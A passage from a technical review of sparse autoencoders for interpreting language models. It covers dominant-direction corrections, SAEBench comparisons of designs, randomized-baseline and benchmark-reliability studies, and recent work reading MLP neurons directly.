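In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 0.99888 and U is 0.00037. The autoencoder therefore explains 99.96% of the total variance, but U_rest is about 0.00037 ÷ 0.00112, so about 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction is unexplained. The reported score understates the error outside that direction by a factor of almost 900. In GPT-2 the factor is about 32, and the unexplained share is 0.44% overall but 14% outside the dominant direction. This approximation of U_rest was accurate to within 0.2% on all nine models in this comparison.

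Released dictionaries vary in how much they need the correction. The typical factor was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 but only 1.02–1.05 for the first Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. For Qwen-Scope it was about 99 on all tokens. Qwen-Scope was trained without activations of extreme length. When Delisle and Tan excluded about 0.8% of tokens for the same reason, the factor fell to about 1.03 in early and middle layers.

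### Removing the direction before training

Delisle and Tan's main fix takes the dominant direction out of the autoencoder's task. If v is that direction, with length 1, and μ is the mean activation, the autoencoder trains on

x − μ − v(v·(x − μ)).

The method adds the mean and the removed part back to the reconstruction before passing it to the language model, which still depends on them. Deleting the dominant component from Qwen's activations raised its loss from 2.6 to 8.4.

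Top-50 sharing, measured with all active latents in the ranking, rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Reconstruction of the remaining variance also improved, by 34% in Qwen and by 1–5% in the other models. On tokens with massive activations, ordinary autoencoders had been using about 63 of their 64 active latents for the dominant direction.

For an existing dictionary, dropping latents whose squared cosine similarity with v is 0.01 or more corrects the importance ranking without retraining. This excludes at most 4% of latents and raises top-50 sharing to 77.5–96%. The corrected rankings were also more useful for editing. Copying the values of five latents from a sentence with a different subject never switched Pythia-1.4B's preferred verb between "is" and "are" when the latents came from the original top 50, but did so 32% of the time when they came from the corrected ranking.

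The fix changes which latents rank as important but has little effect on the rest of the dictionary, where 44–68% of latents recur with or without it. Automated interpretability scores for the top latents rose in five models but fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. At the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the dominant direction accounts for only 11% of the variance, sharing was already 96% and did not improve.

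Leaving out the first token of each text is a simpler remedy that works in GPT-2 but not in Qwen. In GPT-2, it cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 4%. Ranking latents only by their effect on predictions after the first position raised top-50 sharing from 5.5% to 70% with the same dictionaries. In Qwen, the direction still holds 99.7% of the variance without first tokens.

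Part of the effect also comes from setting latents to zero. When the researchers instead replaced each active value with another nonzero value of the same latent, top-50 sharing was 83% in GPT-2 even without the fix, but still only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

### Repeatable mixtures

Checking whether latents recur across training runs can reveal failures that automated interpretability scores miss. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Some of the latents still received high scores, but very few were stable across runs.

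A stable latent can still be wrong. PCA finds the same components in every run, but they don't necessarily match features. An L1 penalty favors merged latents, and setting L0 too low blends features together. Both effects occur in every run, so independent runs can learn the same mixture. Song and colleagues warn that consistent latents can still support plausible but false explanations.

Dictionaries can match the true features closely even when repeatability is low. In one of Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, top-k dictionaries had 160 latents for 80 true features. Their average similarity to the true features was 0.95, but their similarity to one another was only 0.77 because different runs used the spare latents differently.

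L1's high repeatability therefore needs a separate check against known features, and its results on synthetic data were mixed.

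## How the designs compare on real language models

A latent may reappear in every training run and still be wrong, and designs that succeed on synthetic data may fail on real activations. Researchers therefore also test autoencoders on language models, using concepts they can label, such as the topic of a text. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the largest such comparison, ran eight tests on more than 200 sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

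### Tests that do not need the true features

One SAEBench test measures the share of the language model's loss that the reconstruction recovers. Another uses a revised measure of absorption in first-letter latents, which also counts general latents that are weakened but still active. The other six tests measure whether latents are readable and whether they separate concepts.

Automated interpretability again measures how well a written description of a latent predicts when it is active. In SAEBench, a language model uses the description to guess which of 14 new passages activate the latent. Four of them do, and ten are random. The score is the share of correct guesses, so answering "no" every time would score about 71%.

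Sparse probing checks whether a concept has its own latent. For each of 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a biography describes a nurse, the researchers find the latent whose average activation differs most between the two groups of texts. They then train a classifier on that latent alone. Other versions use two or five latents.

Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on data in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so it learns to use gender as well as profession. The researchers then zero the latents most closely linked to gender and test the classifier on data without this correlation. If this raises accuracy from 60% to 74%, and a classifier trained directly on profession reaches 95%, the score is (74 − 60) ÷ (95 − 60), or 0.4.

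Targeted probe perturbation uses one classifier per class, such as accountant or dentist. Suppose setting the "accountant" latents to zero lowers the accountant classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the others' by 2. The score is then 0.18, the difference between the two drops.

SAEBench also includes RAVEL, the test of selective edits described earlier. The last test, unlearning, sets latents that respond to hazardous biology to negative values. It measures how much the model's accuracy drops on questions about that subject while staying intact on other subjects.

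### SAEBench results by design

Karvonen and colleagues trained seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. Dictionary widths ranged from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000. The table gives the results for the widest dictionaries on Gemma. Matryoshka leads mainly at L0 values between 40 and 200.

| Test | Differences between designs |
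|---|---|
| Loss recovered, L0 below 100 | From best to worst: BatchTopK, top-k, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing, L1 |
| Absorption | Matryoshka best, L1 worst |
| Spurious correlation removal | Matryoshka best, L1 worst |
| RAVEL | Matryoshka best, L1 worst |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Matryoshka best, L1 worst |
| Probing with one latent | Small differences; Matryoshka best at the usual L0, but L1 best overall with an L0 above 200 |
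| Automated interpretability | L1 not clearly behind |
| Unlearning | L1 comparable to the others |

Matryoshka beat the other designs by 30–40% on absorption and spurious correlation removal, which were the clearest differences. Top-k, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and gated autoencoders differed much less from one another, and even their differences in reconstruction mostly disappeared when L0 rose above 100.

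Reconstruction was a poor guide to the other results. Matryoshka came fifth of seven on loss recovered at low L0 but first on five other tests. The gated design recovered more loss than p-annealing but had more absorption. L1 was worst on reconstruction and on four other tests, so a very poor reconstruction score may still predict poor results elsewhere.

Wider dictionaries recovered more loss and had more interpretable latents, but most designs scored worse on absorption and spurious correlation removal as width increased. The Matryoshka design generally improved on spurious correlation removal and got only slightly worse on absorption. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in Google DeepMind's released autoencoders for Gemma 2, which have up to a million latents.

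No single L0 was best for every test either. Low values often helped interpretability, while scores on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation were better at values above 400. The team suggests 50–150 as a compromise.

Matryoshka's lead may also depend on the language model, since its advantage on spurious correlation removal did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a small model represents concepts like professions too weakly for the test to work well.

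### Autoencoders with random parts

High scores on these tests would be more convincing if an autoencoder that had learned little scored badly. Korznikov and colleagues checked this with three restricted versions of each design:

- The frozen decoder keeps random decoder directions throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder keeps random encoder directions, so training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
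- The soft-frozen decoder lets each decoder direction move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.

The table shows the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
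| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The best restricted version scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for full training. This test used equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so guessing would score 0.5. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

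In the team's summary, the best restricted version on each test scored 0.87 on interpretability, 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for full training. No single restricted version achieved all three scores. The frozen decoder came closest to full training on probing but did badly on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder matched full training on editing but trailed on probing.

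Korznikov and colleagues also compared the versions at another layer of Gemma and one layer of Llama-3-8B, making 30 comparisons per test. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 for probing with one latent, and 20 for editing. So training improves the scores, but often by less than one would expect if they measured how well a dictionary had learned the model's features.

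Some of the close editing scores are weak evidence about the dictionaries. Half of the RAVEL score comes from leaving other attributes unchanged, so an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5. On Llama, one frozen-decoder version explained none of the variance and its latents classified texts at chance, yet it scored 0.49, compared with 0.53 for the fully trained version. The test was much more informative at layer 12 of Gemma, where the fully trained version scored 0.72.

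The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A decoder direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. A latent with a similarity of 0.6 would fail the usual 0.7 standard for a match, but its decoder direction can still carry a lot of information about the feature, and its encoder can freely learn when the latent should activate.

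Tightening the limit reduced this freedom but did not lower the scores much. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, a decoder direction can reach a similarity of only about 0.31 to such a feature. The variance explained fell to 69%, but probing still scored 0.64 and editing 0.68. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns to select useful combinations from a large, nearly random dictionary, though they have not confirmed this. They present the results as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of SAEs.

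### Which tests are reliable

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six SAEBench tests. To measure noise, he ran each test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. The last column below shows how much two single-run scores must differ before the difference is likely to be real.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
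| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing with one latent, original 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

By this standard, a gap of 0.03 in one-latent probing, like the one between the frozen decoder and full training, could be noise if it came from single runs, but Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which makes smaller gaps detectable. For targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the average score.

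Because a repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing, Chanin adapted three of the tests to *SynthSAEBench*, the synthetic benchmark with known features, and ran them on 35 autoencoders of five designs. He then checked whether the autoencoders with better test scores had also recovered the features better. He measured recovery by the direction match and the F1 score, which reflects whether latents are active on the right inputs.

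| Test | Latents used | Correlation with direction match | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single features | 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Probing, combinations of features | 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

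*Rank correlations. The probing results are for features that the dictionaries had room to learn.*

Probing tracked feature recovery best, but it could not distinguish good dictionaries from better ones. With 16 latents, nearly every trained autoencoder identified single features with over 99% accuracy, even though their direction match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Spurious correlation removal looks acceptable when removing 10 latents, except that 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than a perfect dictionary built from the true features. When removing 500 latents, better dictionaries scored worse. This may be because a clean dictionary represents the misleading cue with only a few latents, so most of the 500 removals damage unrelated features.

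Two metrics also gave odd results on real language models. As Chanin trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, their scores on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation with 500 latents fell, as if training made the dictionaries worse. Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found that autoencoders for a Pythia-1B with random weights scored higher on targeted probe perturbation than those for the trained model. They warned that the two scores may not be comparable, because classifiers start from a lower accuracy on the random model.

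Chanin recommends against using either test. Without them, Matryoshka still leads SAEBench on absorption, RAVEL and one-latent probing in the usual L0 range. The lead on absorption is large, but Chanin did not audit that test because it measures one specific failure rather than overall quality. He also could not check automated interpretability or RAVEL against known features, since both need real language.

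Small design changes are much harder to evaluate. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants with three seeds each and compared them on 34 measures. The differences between variants clearly exceeded random variation on only seven: four measures of reconstruction, two versions of probing with 113 datasets, and RAVEL. On several others, a different variant scored best with each seed. A slightly better score from a single run may therefore be due to chance.

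### Classifiers trained with labels

The more reliable probing test developed from a comparison with ordinary classifiers. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether classifiers trained on SAE latents could beat logistic regression trained directly on the activations. They compared the two with few examples, with wrong labels, and with different kinds of text in training and testing. Ready-made latents might help under these conditions because the classifier would have less to learn, but according to Chanin's summary, the SAE classifiers did worse in all of them.

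This is expected because an encoder computes its code from the activation alone, so the code cannot contain information that the activation lacks, and it usually loses some. A latent can help only by making the information easier to find. A single latent may also cover only part of a concept, as it often did in the board-game experiments.

Labels give an advantage in editing too. The supervised method in SAEBench scored 0.87 on RAVEL, compared with about 0.7 for Chanin's public autoencoder and the one that Korznikov and colleagues fully trained. For steering, prompting and difference in means have also beaten SAE latents. (Some later designs do better, such as AbsTopK and dictionaries of local regions.)

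Peng, Movva and colleagues respond that SAEs are useful for discovering unknown concepts rather than for detecting or acting on known ones. An SAE produces a list of candidate concepts without anyone having to name a concept and label examples first, as training a classifier requires. A researcher could use an SAE to find a latent that is unusually active in one group of texts, work out what it responds to, and then train a classifier to detect that concept reliably.

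This is a strong reply to the probing results, but it also means that most of SAEBench tests SAEs on a task that other methods do better. In discovery, missing a concept is worse than suggesting a false one. Researchers can check a false suggestion on new text and lose only some time, but nothing shows them that a concept is missing. SAEBench's labelled concepts cover only a small fraction of what a language model represents, so good scores on them reveal little about what a dictionary leaves out.

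### Simple cues and diffuse variation

According to a 2026 study of latents linked to reasoning, sparsity may bias what researchers find. A sparse code tends to keep a simple correlate of a behaviour, such as a typical word, and drop variation spread thinly over many directions.

Suppose activations on reasoning text contain a cue, such as the word "therefore", along one direction with strength 3. The content of the reasoning lies along 36 other directions, each with strength 0.5. All 37 directions are perpendicular, so the cue and the content contribute equally to the activation's squared length (3² = 9 and 36 × 0.5² = 9). Soft thresholding with λ = 1 reduces the cue's strength to 2 and sets the 36 content values to zero. A top-k code with one active latent also keeps only the cue.

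A researcher who compares reasoning text with other text will then find a latent that seems to detect reasoning. But the latent may also be active on "therefore" in a recipe and inactive on an argument that avoids the word. The researcher could test for this by adding such words to ordinary text, or by paraphrasing reasoning to remove them. Reading the passages that most strongly activate the latent would not reveal the problem, because they would mostly contain reasoning.

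The example assumes that the content has no latent of its own. If the 36 values always appeared in the same proportions, they would form a single direction with strength 3, and a latent could represent it as easily as it represents the cue. The argument applies to content that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. Allowing more active latents would preserve more of this content, but would spread it over many latents that are hard to recognise as parts of one behaviour.

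### Reading neurons directly

All these methods are based on the assumption that a language model's own units are too hard to interpret. When Anthropic introduced its sparse dictionaries in 2023, its *Decomposing language models into understandable components* called uninterpretable neurons "a serious roadblock". In October and November 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and in Anthropic's Fellows Program challenged this assumption.

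Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. A neuron's roles may seem unrelated, but often one developed from another in small steps. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues treated each neuron's positive and negative values separately. About 90% of these halves had one main role, and about 7% had two related ones.

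Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as one role and on whether weak activations matter, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis. If he is right that networks rarely pack unrelated concepts together, the main argument for dictionaries with more latents than dimensions is much weaker.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of these MLPs' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

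They also had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write descriptions of them. The team tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A language model used a description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- It predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Using these predictions in place of the real values undid 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron.
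- It wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The second test is stricter than automated interpretability in SAEBench, because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron is active and preserve its effect on the model. But the test covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their values are in the top or bottom 3%, and that descriptions are less precise for weaker activations.

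Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons do to the output as well as what activates them. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, much as a latent adds its decoder direction. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes the name "John" in prompts about two subjects that look unrelated: John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the writer of the Gospel of John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

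Neurons also work in some practical tasks without further training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activated them, and their effects on the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled data. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

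### Neurons and SAEs compared

One of the two direct comparisons between neurons and SAEs measures sparsity, and the other measures readability. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and used this result to trace circuits, the sets of units that produce a particular behaviour, directly through neurons. Karvonen and colleagues found that public SAEs for Gemma 2 clearly beat both MLP neurons and principal components in their automated interpretability test.

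Both results can be true, because a behaviour can depend on only a few neurons even if each is hard to describe. The readability result may partly reflect how the descriptions were written. SAEBench used short descriptions based on a sample of active passages, whereas the agents at Goodfire could run experiments. The agents' 95% accuracy cannot be compared directly with SAE scores, because the language model and the test differ too. A fair comparison would use the same agents and tests for neurons and for latents trained on the same layer.

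Whether neurons seem sparse also depends on whether one counts the share of neurons a model needs or the number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has many more neurons, so it needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

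Even the Goodfire experiment kept 320 neurons per layer for each token, whereas Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50–150 active latents. The neuron test is harder in one respect, because it removes weak activations in every layer at once, while SAE tests usually replace the activation at a single layer.

Using neurons as features avoids two problems with learned dictionaries. The full set of neurons has no reconstruction error, and a given language model always has the same neurons, whereas SAE latents vary with the SAE's training seed. However, neurons exist only inside MLPs. Most of the SAEs in these comparisons operate on the residual stream, which also carries token embeddings and attention outputs that neurons do not describe.
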